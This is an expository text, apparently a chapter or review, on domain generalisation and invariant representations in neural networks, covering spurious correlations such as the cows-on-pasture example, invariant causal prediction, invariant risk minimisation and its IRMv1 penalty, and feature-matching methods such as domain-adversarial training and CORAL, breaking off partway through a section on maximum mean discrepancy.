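# Invariant representations and domain generalisation as routes to robust features in neural networks

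## Why learned features fail on new data, and what invariance means

Domain generalisation is the field that studies how to train a model on data from several sources so that it also works on a new source that supplied no training data. This is difficult because a neural network learns whatever patterns in its training data help it predict, and some of those patterns hold nowhere else. One family of methods compares the sources and keeps the features whose relation to the right answer is the same in all of them, on the assumption that this relation will also hold in the new source. Researchers call this property invariance. A separate field, interpretability, looks inside trained networks for features that people can recognise and name. Some researchers in that field hope, though they don't always say so, that the recognisable features are also the dependable ones.

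### Cows, camels and pasture

The standard illustration is a thought experiment by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), in which someone trains a network to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network does well on photographs like these but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it reduced its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

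The cow half of the story is real. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona gave a commercial image tagger a photo of a cow in an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. They then measured the effect with camera traps, the fixed, motion-triggered cameras that biologists use to monitor wildlife. A classifier trained on images from ten cameras misnamed the animal in 19% of new images from those cameras and 41% of images from nine other cameras in the same region. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which describes an open-source model for British mammals, warns that such models "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals".

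Much larger models have the same weakness. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 photographs with a misleading cue, such as an umbrella held up in bright sunshine when the question is about the weather. All 15 vision-language models they tested did worse than random guessing on these photographs, although nearly all scored above 70% on ordinary questions. The photographs were selected from the mistakes of one of those models, GPT-4o, so the scores exaggerate how often this happens. Newer models have since replaced all 15, but *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists links between objects and their usual backgrounds as an important source of error.

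### Environments and risk

An environment, or domain, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera. Formally, environment e is a joint probability distribution over inputs X and labels Y. Distribution shift is any difference in distribution between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) distinguish two forms in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*: covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes (for instance, more of the photographs show beaches), and concept shift, where the relation between input and label changes.

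A network can be divided into two parts. The representation, written Φ, turns the input into a list of internal features, and the last layer turns those features into an answer. A feature is spurious if its relation to the label changes between environments, and invariant if that relation is the same in every environment considered. Whether a feature counts as invariant therefore depends on which environments are considered. If every collection of photographs had exactly the same share of its cows on grass, it would be impossible to tell from the data that pasture is spurious.

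Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two collections, with 80% of cows on pasture in the first and 90% in the second. To make the example computable, we can assume that half the animals in each collection are camels, with 20% of camels on pasture in the first and 10% in the second. We can also assume that the network has a rough reading of the animal's shape, which is correct 80% of the time everywhere.

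The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its average loss there:

R^e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X^e), Y^e)]

where ℓ measures how wrong one prediction is. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is just ordinary training, minimises the average of this quantity over the pooled training data. Counting errors as the loss, the rule "green means cow" is wrong 20% of the time in the first collection and 10% in the second, or 15% on average. The shape rule is wrong 20% of the time. ERM therefore prefers pasture, and provided the two cues err independently it follows pasture whenever they disagree.

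Now add a third collection with the backgrounds reversed, so that 10% of cows and 90% of camels stand on grass. The pasture rule is wrong 90% of the time and the shape rule still 20%. The usual yardstick for this kind of failure is the worst-case risk,

R^OOD(f) = max over e in E_all of R^e(f)

where OOD stands for "out of distribution" and E_all is the set of all environments in which the predictor might have to work. Over these three collections the worst-case risk is 90% for pasture and 20% for shape, the opposite ranking from ERM's.

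Arjovsky acknowledges faults in this worst-case measure in his thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019). If the hardest environment is foggy, it alone sets the score, so two predictors that do equally badly in fog score the same even if one is much better in sunshine. Averaging over possible environments would avoid this, but it requires a probability for each environment, and those probabilities are hard to specify and often impossible to compute with. A larger problem is that someone has to choose the set of environments, E_all, and no method can succeed if that set includes environments unrelated to the training data.

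The same failure has a second cause, which is easily confused with the first. In the numbers above, pasture is the better cue in training, so more data from the same two collections would not help. In real photographs, the full shape of a cow is a nearly perfect cue and pasture is not, so Arjovsky points out that ERM would learn to use shape if it had unlimited data. It fails because data are limited and a large network can fit them in many ways, and training tends to find the simple ones. Zhang and colleagues describe this as shortcut learning, in which gradient descent, the usual training procedure, picks up strong and simple correlations regardless of where they come from.

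In both cases, ordinary practice discards useful information. The change from 80% to 90% is the only sign in the training data that pasture is unreliable. Pooling and shuffling the photographs removes that sign, so methods for finding invariance start by keeping the environments separate.

### Which data each setup allows

Three research setups address such shifts, and they differ in what the developer may see before the test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes the differences roughly as follows.

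| Setup | From the training environments | From the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | Labelled data | Nothing |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled data | Unlabelled data |
| Transfer learning | Unlabelled data (in practice often labelled) | Labelled data |

In domain adaptation, the developer has unlabelled beach photographs and can at least see that the backgrounds have changed. In transfer learning, the developer has a few labelled ones, which are enough to train a new last layer. Φ therefore only needs to contain a useful feature somewhere, even if the old last layer ignored it. In domain generalisation, the developer has no beach photographs, labelled or unlabelled. According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, one must then assume that some statistical regularity holds in both the training environments and the new one, and the algorithms differ in which regularity they assume.

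### Three things that may stay constant

Three candidates recur in the literature.

- The feature distribution, P(Φ(X)). The features take each value equally often in every environment, whatever the labels are.
- The class-conditional distribution, P(Φ(X)|Y). Among cows the features take each value equally often in every environment, and the same holds among camels.
- The label given the features, E[Y|Φ(X)]. Among pictures with the same feature value, the same share are cows in every environment. The comparison covers only values that occur in all of them.

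Invariant risk minimisation aims to meet the third requirement, and feature-matching methods aim to meet the first or second. Wang and Veitch (2022) observe in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* that these requirements often contradict one another.

Pasture meets the first requirement, a constant feature distribution, because exactly half the photographs in each of the three collections are green. But the share of green photographs that show a cow goes from 80% to 90% to 10%. A method that checked only the first requirement would therefore accept pasture, even though it is the cue that causes the failure on new data.

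Shape can also fail if the mix of animals changes, for example from half cows to nine-tenths cows, even if the shape reading is still correct for 80% of cows and 80% of camels.

| Quantity | Half cows | Nine-tenths cows |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that read as cow-shaped | 50% | 74% |
| Cows that read as cow-shaped | 80% | 80% |
| Cow-shaped pictures that show a cow | 80% | 97% |
| Camel-shaped pictures that show a cow | 20% | 69% |

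The class-conditional distribution stays the same, but the other two quantities change so much that the best guess for a camel-shaped picture is "camel" in the first collection and "cow" in the second. No single last layer is therefore optimal for both collections, even though the cows, the camels and the shape detector are unchanged.

Arjovsky and colleagues use the same shift, from one half to nine-tenths, as an argument against matching feature distributions. If the features are distributed identically in both collections, so are the answers, and a classifier that is right about the first collection must call half of the second one cows. At least four in ten of those answers are wrong. (Their paper gives a harsher limit, an accuracy of at most 20%, which looks like a slip; the arithmetic allows up to 60%.)

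The conflict eases when the share of each label is the same in every domain. Class-conditional invariance then makes the joint distribution of features and labels the same across domains, and the other two invariances follow. However, none of the three is much use alone. A representation that maps every photograph to zero satisfies the first two, so any method of this kind must also require accurate prediction.

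### Looking inside the network

The discussion so far has treated features such as "pasture" as if one could look inside the network and find them. Two tools come close to making this possible.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's internal activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input. The idea goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The researcher freezes the network, records the activations at one layer for many inputs, and trains the probe to predict some property from them, such as whether a photograph contains grass. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (2021), the probe is a function g from the activations f_l(x) at layer l to a property z. High accuracy shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the network uses it. A network that classifies entirely by shape may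 still clearly encode whether grass is present, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge caution about what can be concluded from the mere presence of information.

A probe finds only properties that someone thought to look for. Inspecting single units avoids that restriction but runs into another problem, which Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe under the name polysemanticity: one unit often responds to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull these apart. It is a second, small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary,

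x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here each dᵢ is a fixed direction, b is a constant, and fᵢ(x), which is zero or positive, gives the strength of feature i on this input. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term keeps the copy close to the original. The second penalises every active feature, with λ setting the strength of the penalty, which pushes most of them to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model by Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word).

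An interpretable feature is a direction or unit in a network whose activity a person can describe and check. "Scaling Monosemanticity" describes one that responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper uses two checks to support such a description, neither of which involves a second environment: the concept should reliably be present when the feature is active, and turning the feature up or down should change the model's output accordingly.

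### Invariant, causal, transferable, interpretable

These four properties have separate definitions, so a "good" feature need not have all of them. A feature is invariant relative to a set of environments and to one of the three quantities above. It is causal, in the strict sense, if changing it would change the label. It is transferable if a new last layer, trained on labelled data from another environment or task, can use it.

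Pasture is a poor feature for recognising cows, although it is easy to interpret and would transfer very well to mapping land use from photographs. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. That feature is also easy to understand, but it doesn't help a model identify a fish in the sea.

Causation and invariance are easy to confuse, partly because much of the theory of invariance grew out of causal inference. A feature can be invariant without being a cause of the label. Wang and Veitch discuss a system that screens photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. The damaged blood vessels in the picture are an effect of the disease, but the chance that a patient with the disease shows such damage can be the same in every clinic, even as the room lighting varies. A cause of the label may also fail to be invariant.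 If shape determines whether an animal counts as a cow, and two countries keep different breeds, then the distribution of shapes differs between the countries, even among cows alone. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) makes this point formally for the first two kinds of invariance. The direction of causation can also be unclear. If a person looked at the photograph and typed "cow", the picture came before the label, and Arjovsky and colleagues suggest, in the dialogue that closes their paper, that much of image classification is causal in that sense.

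It is still unclear how far any of these properties implies the others. The two questions that matter most in practice are whether features that are invariant across a few training environments remain invariant in a new one, and whether features that people can interpret also generalise.

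## From invariant causal prediction to invariant risk minimisation

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to distinguish causes from mere correlations, had a version of this idea long before machine learning did. If a variable causes an outcome, the outcome should respond to it in the same way when something else in the system changes. Economists wrote about this property in the 1940s and called it autonomy. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) turned it into a statistical test, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tried to turn that test into a method for training neural networks.

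### Structural equations and interventions

A structural equation model is a list of rules, one per variable, each of which computes its variable from other variables plus random noise. Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables:

X₁ ← N(0, v)

Y ← X₁ + N(0, v)

X₂ ← Y + N(0, 1)

N(0, v) is a fresh draw of noise with mean zero and variance v, and the arrow means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. X₁ is a direct cause, or parent, of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. For example, X₁ could be a patient's exposure to a toxin, Y the damage to the liver, and X₂ a blood test that measures the damage with a small error, all three relative to the average patient. The task is to predict the damage.

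An intervention replaces one or more of the rules and leaves the others unchanged. For example, a hospital that buys a less accurate blood test replaces the rule for X₂, and a factory that holds everyone's exposure at one level replaces the rule for X₁. Each intervention yields a new joint distribution, and so a new environment.

Linear regression picks the weights that minimise the average squared error. When it predicts Y from all of Y's parents, these are the weights in Y's own rule, because the remaining noise is independent of the parents. An intervention on another variable can change the parents' values, but not the rule for Y or the noise, so the regression gives the same weights. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) prove this for linear models in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, provided that no intervention acts on Y itself.

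The argument holds only when the regression includes all the parents of Y. Suppose that Y = A + B + noise and B = cA + noise. A regression on A alone gives A a weight of 1 + c, because A also carries information about B, and an intervention that changes c will change that weight. The argument also fails for effects of Y, as the liver example shows when v is 10 in one environment and 20 in another.

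| Predict Y from | Weights, v = 10 | Weights, v = 20 | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 2v/(2v + 1) |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091, 0.909 | 0.048, 0.952 | 1/(v + 1), v/(v + 1) |

(The original paper prints these formulas with the standard deviation σ instead of the variance σ².) Only the regression on X₁ gives the same result both times. As v grows, exposure predicts damage less accurately while the blood test stays as accurate as before, so the regression on both variables gives more weight to the test.

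On the pooled data, ordinary training (ERM) gives exposure (X₁) a weight of about 0.06 and the blood test (X₂) a weight of about 0.94. Its mean squared error is below 1 in both environments. The invariant rule, which predicts from exposure alone, has errors of 10 and 20, so it is much less accurate as long as the blood test keeps working. If a new hospital has v = 10 but a test with an error variance of 100, the ERM predictor's error rises to about 88, while the exposure rule's stays at 10. The two rules have equal error when the test's error variance is about 11, so a moderately worse test would still be worth using.

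The exposure rule is clearly better only under the worst-case measure. Arjovsky and colleagues allow interventions as extreme as fixing X₂ at a million, and if interventions can be of any size, any linear rule that gives X₂ some weight has unbounded error. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe the same trade-off for cows and camels in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. Ignoring the background is the best choice where no animal appears against its usual background, but it can reduce accuracy where more than half of the animals do.

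### Invariant causal prediction

ICP reverses the argument about parents. If the regression on the true parents is the same in every environment, one can look for sets of variables with that property and find the variables they share. The procedure of Peters and colleagues has three steps.

1. For every subset S of the input variables, including the empty one, test the hypothesis that the regression of Y on S has the same weights in all environments and that its residuals (the differences between the actual and predicted values) have the same distribution in all of them.
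2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Return the variables that belong to every subset kept.

In a variant of the liver example, the two environments differ only in the variance of exposure, which is 10 in the first and 20 in the second. The noise in Y still has a variance of 10, and the blood test still has a variance of 1.

| Subset | Weights in the two environments | Residual variances | Result |
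|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 20 and 30 | Rejected |
| X₁ | 1 and 1 | 10 and 10 | Kept |
| X₂ | 0.952 and 0.968 | 0.952 and 0.968 | Rejected |
| X₁ and X₂ | (0.091, 0.909) both times | 0.909 and 0.909 | Kept |

The pair survives because the blood test works equally well in both places. The intersection of the two surviving subsets is X₁, the true cause. Extra variables can also survive because, according to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), any set that contains all the parents of Y and none of its descendants is invariant. The parents are then only the smallest invariant set, and even this requires the environments to meet certain conditions.

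The intersection also gives ICP its guarantee. Write S* for the true set of parents and Ŝ for the set that ICP returns. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every variable ICP selects is a direct cause of Y. This holds because the test accepts S* with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it does, the intersection of the accepted sets contains only variables in S*. ICP doesn't require knowing which variables the interventions changed, as long as the rule that generates Y stayed the same. Peters and colleagues also mostly assume that no hidden variable influences both Y and its direct causes. They show how to relax this assumption, but the tests then become much harder to compute.

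Invariant causal prediction can test for invariance in two ways. The first fits the regression on all environments but one, predicts Y in the environment left out, and checks whether the errors are larger than expected by chance. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals between environments.

One of their examples comes from experiments in which biologists switched off yeast genes one at a time. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied much more in the altered cells than in normal ones, which rules out the empty set. The difference was no longer significant once the regression included the activity of another gene, YPL273W, so the set containing only YPL273W is accepted. ICP then identifies YPL273W as a cause, unless a set without that gene is also accepted, in which case ICP identifies no causes.

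The guarantee limits false discoveries but not missed ones. With a single environment, ICP has nothing to compare, so it cannot reject the empty set and returns no variables. With unlimited data, adding environments can only enlarge the set that ICP identifies. Peters and colleagues prove that it finds all the parents in a linear model with Gaussian noise if, for example, a separate experiment fixes each variable other than Y at a value different from its usual mean. Fixing variables at their means may not be enough. Suppose that Y = X₂ + X₃ + noise and X₃ = −X₂ + noise, so that the two causes partly cancel. If the noise terms behind X₂ and X₃ have the same zero-mean distribution, fixing either variable at zero leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. ICP then cannot reject the empty set using the observational data and these two experiments, so it finds neither cause. Gu and colleagues say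 that ICP easily returns the empty set when there are too few interventions.

Without running an experiment, a researcher can split one dataset into environments using any variable that Y does not influence, such as something recorded earlier, and the guarantee still holds. Splitting by Y or by one of its effects would break the guarantee. For instance, if the researcher split patients by their blood test results, those in the high group would tend to have more damage than their exposure predicts, so even the regression on the true cause would differ between the groups.

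The computation ICP needs grows quickly with the number of variables, because it tests every subset of them. Twenty variables have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) subsets, and each additional variable doubles the number. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the subsets, since only 1,351 subsets of twenty variables contain three or fewer. They also suggest screening out irrelevant variables first with a standard sparse regression method. Both shortcuts need an extra assumption, and Gu and colleagues show that some such assumption is unavoidable. They prove that even with two environments whose variances and covariances are known exactly, it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of variables gives the same non-zero regression in both. No algorithm can therefore decide this efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. The problem stays hard even when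 the data are rich enough to determine the answer uniquely.

Two further limits of ICP matter more for neural networks. The first is that ICP assumes the measured variables are themselves the causes and effects. This is reasonable for exposure and blood tests but not for pixels, because no subset of pixels corresponds to a variable such as the cow's shape.

ICP also fails if the noise in Y changes between environments, as it does in the original example, where v affects both X₁ and Y. The residuals from X₁ then have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so with enough data the tests reject every set, including the correct one, and ICP finds no cause. With only a hundred observations per environment, the tests would usually reject X₁ and the empty set, whose residual variances differ by a factor of two, but keep X₂, whose weights differ by only 0.02. ICP would then wrongly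 identify the blood test as a cause of liver damage. The theorem still holds, because it assumes that the noise in Y stays the same, but a user might not notice that the assumption had failed.

### Invariant risk minimisation as a constrained problem

IRM drops both requirements. It learns a representation Φ instead of selecting variables, and it asks only that the best prediction from Φ be the same everywhere, whatever the spread of the errors. In the notation introduced earlier, with w for the last layer and w∘Φ for the whole predictor, the problem is:

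minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: in every training environment e, no other last layer on top of Φ has a lower risk than w

For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the best last layer outputs the expected label given the features. The constraint therefore requires E[Y|Φ(X)] to be the same across environments, which is the third kind of invariance described earlier.

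In the original liver example, with v = 10 and v = 20, a representation that passes on only X₁ meets the constraint, because a weight of 1 is optimal in both environments, while any representation that passes on X₂, alone or with X₁, violates it. A representation that always outputs zero also meets the constraint, since every last layer on top of it gives the same error. The sum of the errors is 30 for X₁ and 60 for the zero representation, so IRM selects X₁, which ICP could not do here.

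ICP has the advantage in the other version of the example, where only the spread of exposure changed. Two sets of variables were invariant there, and ICP returned their intersection. IRM takes the invariant predictor with the lowest error, which also uses the blood test and so reduces the error from 10 to 0.909. That predictor would fail at a hospital with a worse test. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classifiers, states that spurious correlations must vary across the training environments, a condition this example violates.

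Arjovsky proves in his thesis that invariance and causation coincide when the set of environments contains every possible intervention on a structural equation model except those on the rule for Y. A predictor is then invariant over the set exactly when it predicts Y from its direct causes alone, and exactly when it has the lowest possible worst-case risk. The proof uses environments that fix all the inputs at chosen values. The inputs then carry no information about the noise in Y, so the best prediction depends only on the values of the direct causes. Arjovsky stresses that the result needs all of these interventions. A smaller set of environments admits other invariant predictors besides the causal one.

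*Against All Likelihood* (2026) returns to the three-variable example to make the philosophical point that what stays invariant there is a mechanism. The link to causation is looser in image classification. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that causal relations hold between the things a camera records, and that invariant correlations among pixels serve as a proxy for those relations.

### From the constraint to IRMv1

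The constrained problem is hard to solve directly because, for every candidate Φ, one would have to train a separate last layer in each environment to check whether the shared one is optimal. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the problem in stages with a practical objective called IRMv1.

They begin by turning the constraint into a penalty. The new objective is

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ D(w, Φ, e) ]

where D measures how far w is from being optimal in environment e, and λ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy.

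An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and the last layer that would be optimal in environment e. The liver example shows why this fails. Let Φ output X₁ and cX₂, so that c controls how much of the blood test gets through, and let w = (1, 0), which reads only X₁. The invariant solution is c = 0. For any other c, the optimal last layer in environment e has the weights 1/(v + 1) and v/((v + 1)c), because it multiplies the test back up to undo the scaling by c. The squared distance is then

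(v/(v + 1))² (1 + 1/c²)

For v = 10, the penalty is about 83 at c = 0.1 and 1.65 at c = 1, and it levels off near 0.83 for large c. The paper describes it as approaching zero, which is inconsistent with the formula. At c = 0, the penalty drops to zero. The invariant solution is therefore an isolated point surrounded by very high values, and a method that follows the slope downhill will move away from it.

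The trouble comes from solving for the optimal last layer, which involves dividing by a quantity that goes to zero. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the division by checking instead whether w satisfies the equations that define the optimum. For squared error these say that E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], and the new penalty is the squared size of the difference between the two sides:

D(w, Φ, e) = ‖ E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY] ‖²

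In the example this equals c²v², a smooth, bowl-shaped function of c with its minimum at c = 0. The difference inside the bars is also half the gradient of the squared error with respect to w, so the penalty measures how steeply the error in environment e changes as the last layer changes.

Training could still make the penalty vanish without making Φ any more invariant, because multiplying Φ by a small number γ and dividing w by γ leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies the penalty by γ². Training only Φ and keeping w fixed prevents this. In principle, fixing w does not restrict the model, because Φ can absorb any change that the last layer would have made.

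It is less obvious that w can be a single number. For a linear predictor with a vector of weights u, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that some representation and some shared optimal last layer produce u if and only if

uᵀ∇Rᵉ(u) = 0 in every environment e

The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes when all the weights grow by the same proportion. It is therefore enough to multiply the whole output by a dummy number w, set w to 1, and ask whether any environment would prefer another value. This question makes sense for any loss, and it gives the final objective:

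minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

Φ is now the entire network, including its output. In a classifier, w multiplies the logits, so the penalty is zero when making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in any environment.

Squaring the average gradient of a small batch overestimates the penalty, because random error is squared as well. Multiplying the gradients of two independent batches from the same environment avoids this bias. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), a study of concepts inside language models, still uses this method for its IRM baseline. It splits each environment's examples into even- and odd-numbered halves, multiplies the two gradients, and raises λ from 1 to its final value during training.

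### What a zero penalty implies in the example

The two-variable example is small enough to work out completely. Let the predictor be aX₁ + bX₂. In an environment with variance v, the gradient with respect to the dummy number is zero when

v(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0

With one environment, the solutions form an ellipse in the plane of a and b, and the ordinary regression on both variables is one of them. A second environment with a different v adds another equation of the same form. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the bracket must be zero, so b² must be zero too. With b = 0, the equation reduces to a² = a, so a is 0 or 1. With two environments, therefore, only two predictors have zero penalty, the causal rule X₁ and the null predictor, which always outputs zero.

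The penalty doesn't distinguish between these two, so the error term must rule out the null predictor. The same holds more generally. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) writes the penalty for a feature used with strength β as the average over environments of (−cₑβ + qₑβ²)², where cₑ measures how quickly the loss first falls as β grows from zero and qₑ measures how strongly it curves back up. The penalty is always zero at β = 0, and it is zero at some other strength only if cₑ/qₑ is the same in every environment.

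When λ is very large, the null predictor and the causal rule become separate minima of the objective, and initialisation can determine which one training reaches. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to initialisation. Starting with a small λ gives the error term time to move the network away from the null predictor.

A small λ also causes problems, because the best predictor matches the causal rule exactly only in the limit of an infinite λ. In this example it still gives the blood test a weight of about 0.23 when λ = 1,000, and about 0.03 when λ = 1,000,000. The weight falls slowly because the ellipses of the two environments touch at the causal rule without crossing, so a predictor can move some way along both with almost no penalty. The sample code in the original paper weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error.

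### The linear guarantee

None of this yet says that invariance in the training environments carries over to new ones. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does for a class of linear problems. They assume that

Y = Z₁·γ + ε and X = S(Z₁, Z₂)

The label is a weighted sum of hidden variables Z₁, with fixed weights γ, plus noise ε that has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. Other hidden variables, Z₂, may be related to the noise in any way, and this relation may change between environments. The model's input X is a list of d numbers that a fixed matrix S produces by mixing Z₁ and Z₂, but a linear map can still recover Z₁ from X. In the liver example, the input would be only two blends of exposure and test result. ICP could not work with such data, because neither blend is a cause.

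Let Φ be a linear representation of rank r, meaning that it preserves r independent directions of X and discards the other d − r. The theorem says that if a predictor built on Φ is invariant in the training environments, it is invariant in all environments, provided the training environments meet two conditions:

- There are more than d − r + d/r of them.
- They are sufficiently diverse. For every non-zero vector x, the vectors E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε], one from each environment, span more than d − r dimensions.

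The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the predictor differs from the true invariant one, and let x be the difference between their weights. Because the last layer is optimal in every environment, Φ must send every vector in the diversity condition to zero. But Φ discards only d − r dimensions, and the vectors span more than that, so the two predictors must be the same.

The theorem requires many environments. With 100 inputs, it requires 53 if the representation preserves half of the directions and 200 if it preserves only one. In the two-variable example, with r = 1, it requires four, although the algebra above needed only two. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic for this reason. Their simulations had ten causal inputs and ten that were effects of the label, and used three training environments where the theorem would require 13. IRM recovered the true weights more accurately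 than ERM in all eight versions of the simulation, in most cases by orders of magnitude. It also did better than ICP, which rejected most of the true causes.

The diversity condition may be the harder one to trust. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the sets of covariances that violate it have measure zero, so environments drawn at random would almost never violate it, but real environments are not drawn at random. The liver example violates the condition when only exposure differs between the two hospitals, which is a very natural case, and adding a hundred more hospitals that differ only in exposure would not help. The condition also does not account for sample size. Environments with v = 10 and v = 10.001 satisfy it as well as 10 and 20 do, but no realistic amount of data would distinguish them.

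### The missing nonlinear guarantee

Arjovsky and colleagues had no comparable theorem for nonlinear representations, such as those in neural networks. They expected each environment's constraint to remove one degree of freedom, so that enough environments would leave only the invariant solution. But they reported that they could not find a nonlinear version of the diversity condition that they could prove almost always holds. Arjovsky's thesis does contain a nonlinear theorem, but it assumes such a condition, and he calls the theorem "mostly illustrative". It requires more environments than the number of parameters divided by the number of features, so a network with a million parameters and 100 features would need over 10,000 environments. According to the paper's web page in April 2022, making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem".

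The penalty is also weaker in the nonlinear case. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the output would reduce the loss, and a predictor can pass this check even though E[Y|Φ(X)] differs between environments. Checking against more flexible last layers is difficult, because a zero gradient then no longer implies that the layer is optimal. If the model is too simple, the invariance constraint can instead rule out every useful predictor. For example, X is the only cause of Y when Y = X², but if X is symmetric around zero with a spread that varies between environments, the only invariant linear rule is the null predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest, in the dialogue that closes their paper, lowering λ in such cases and falling back towards ERM.

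The thesis gives one nonlinear case in which two environments are enough. A binary label has a hidden cause that takes finitely many values and a hidden binary effect. The input is an unknown but invertible function of the cause and the effect. The effect agrees with the label at a different rate in each environment, as pasture does with "cow". For almost any pair of rates, every representation Φ with the same E[Y|Φ(X)] in both environments does not depend on the effect. Colored MNIST, the image test on which Arjovsky and colleagues tried IRM, belongs to this family. However, the theorem requires the full conditional expectation to match, which is a stronger condition than IRMv1 checks. Later theorems also describe nonlinear problems where IRM fails.

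## Other training objectives and the invariance each assumes

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) assumes that the best prediction from the features stays the same across environments. Other methods assume that something else stays fixed, such as the distribution of the features or the size of the error. We can use the liver example to test what each assumption implies. In that example, exposure X₁ and the noise in liver damage Y both have variance v, which is 10 at one hospital and 20 at another. The blood test X₂ equals Y plus an error of variance 1.

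### The bound behind feature matching

Feature matching comes from domain adaptation, with a labelled source environment S and an unlabelled target environment T. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in the 2000s that every classifier h in a given class satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d(S, T) + λ*

apart from a term that shrinks as the data grow. Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates in the two environments. To find d, take any two classifiers in the class and compare how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. The largest possible gap between those two rates is d. The last term, λ*, is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

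Feature-matching methods choose a representation Φ that reduces the source error and d, both of which a developer can estimate without target labels. They usually treat λ* as a constant, but Arjovsky and colleagues point out that it also depends on Φ, so a method can reduce d while raising λ*.

### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, estimate the difference between environments with a second network g, the domain classifier. It receives the features Φ(x) and tries to name the environment they came from. If it does no better than chance, the features carry no information about the environment that g can use. The objective is

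L_label(w∘Φ) − λ L_domain(g∘Φ)

where L_label is the usual loss on the source labels and L_domain is the domain classifier's loss. Training minimises this over Φ and the last layer w, and maximises it over g. Each step does three things:

1. It changes w to reduce the label loss.
2. It changes g to reduce the domain loss.
3. It changes Φ to reduce the label loss and increase the domain loss.

Ganin and colleagues do all three at once by placing a gradient reversal layer between Φ and g. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass.

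One test of domain-adversarial training uses points that form two interlocking half-moons, one per class, as the source data and the same pattern rotated by 35 degrees as the target. An ordinary network misclassified some target points, while the adversarial network classified every source and target point correctly. The test suits the method well because rotation doesn't change the proportion of points in each class.

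### Matching covariances and whole distributions

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, needs no second network. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, compute the covariance matrix of the d features in each environment, C_S and C_T, on every training batch and add the penalty

‖C_S − C_T‖² / 4d²

where the norm sums the squared differences between all the entries. Since a constant representation would also bring this penalty to zero, Sun and Saenko add it to the classification loss, with a weight that makes the two losses about equal at the end of training.

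Two distributions can have the same covariance and still have quite different shapes. For example, a feature that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has the same variance as a standard normal distribution. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges this limitation of CORAL. CORAL also ignores a change in the mean, since computing a covariance subtracts the mean.

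Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole distributions. It uses a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two feature vectors are:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, z)] + E[k(z, z′)]

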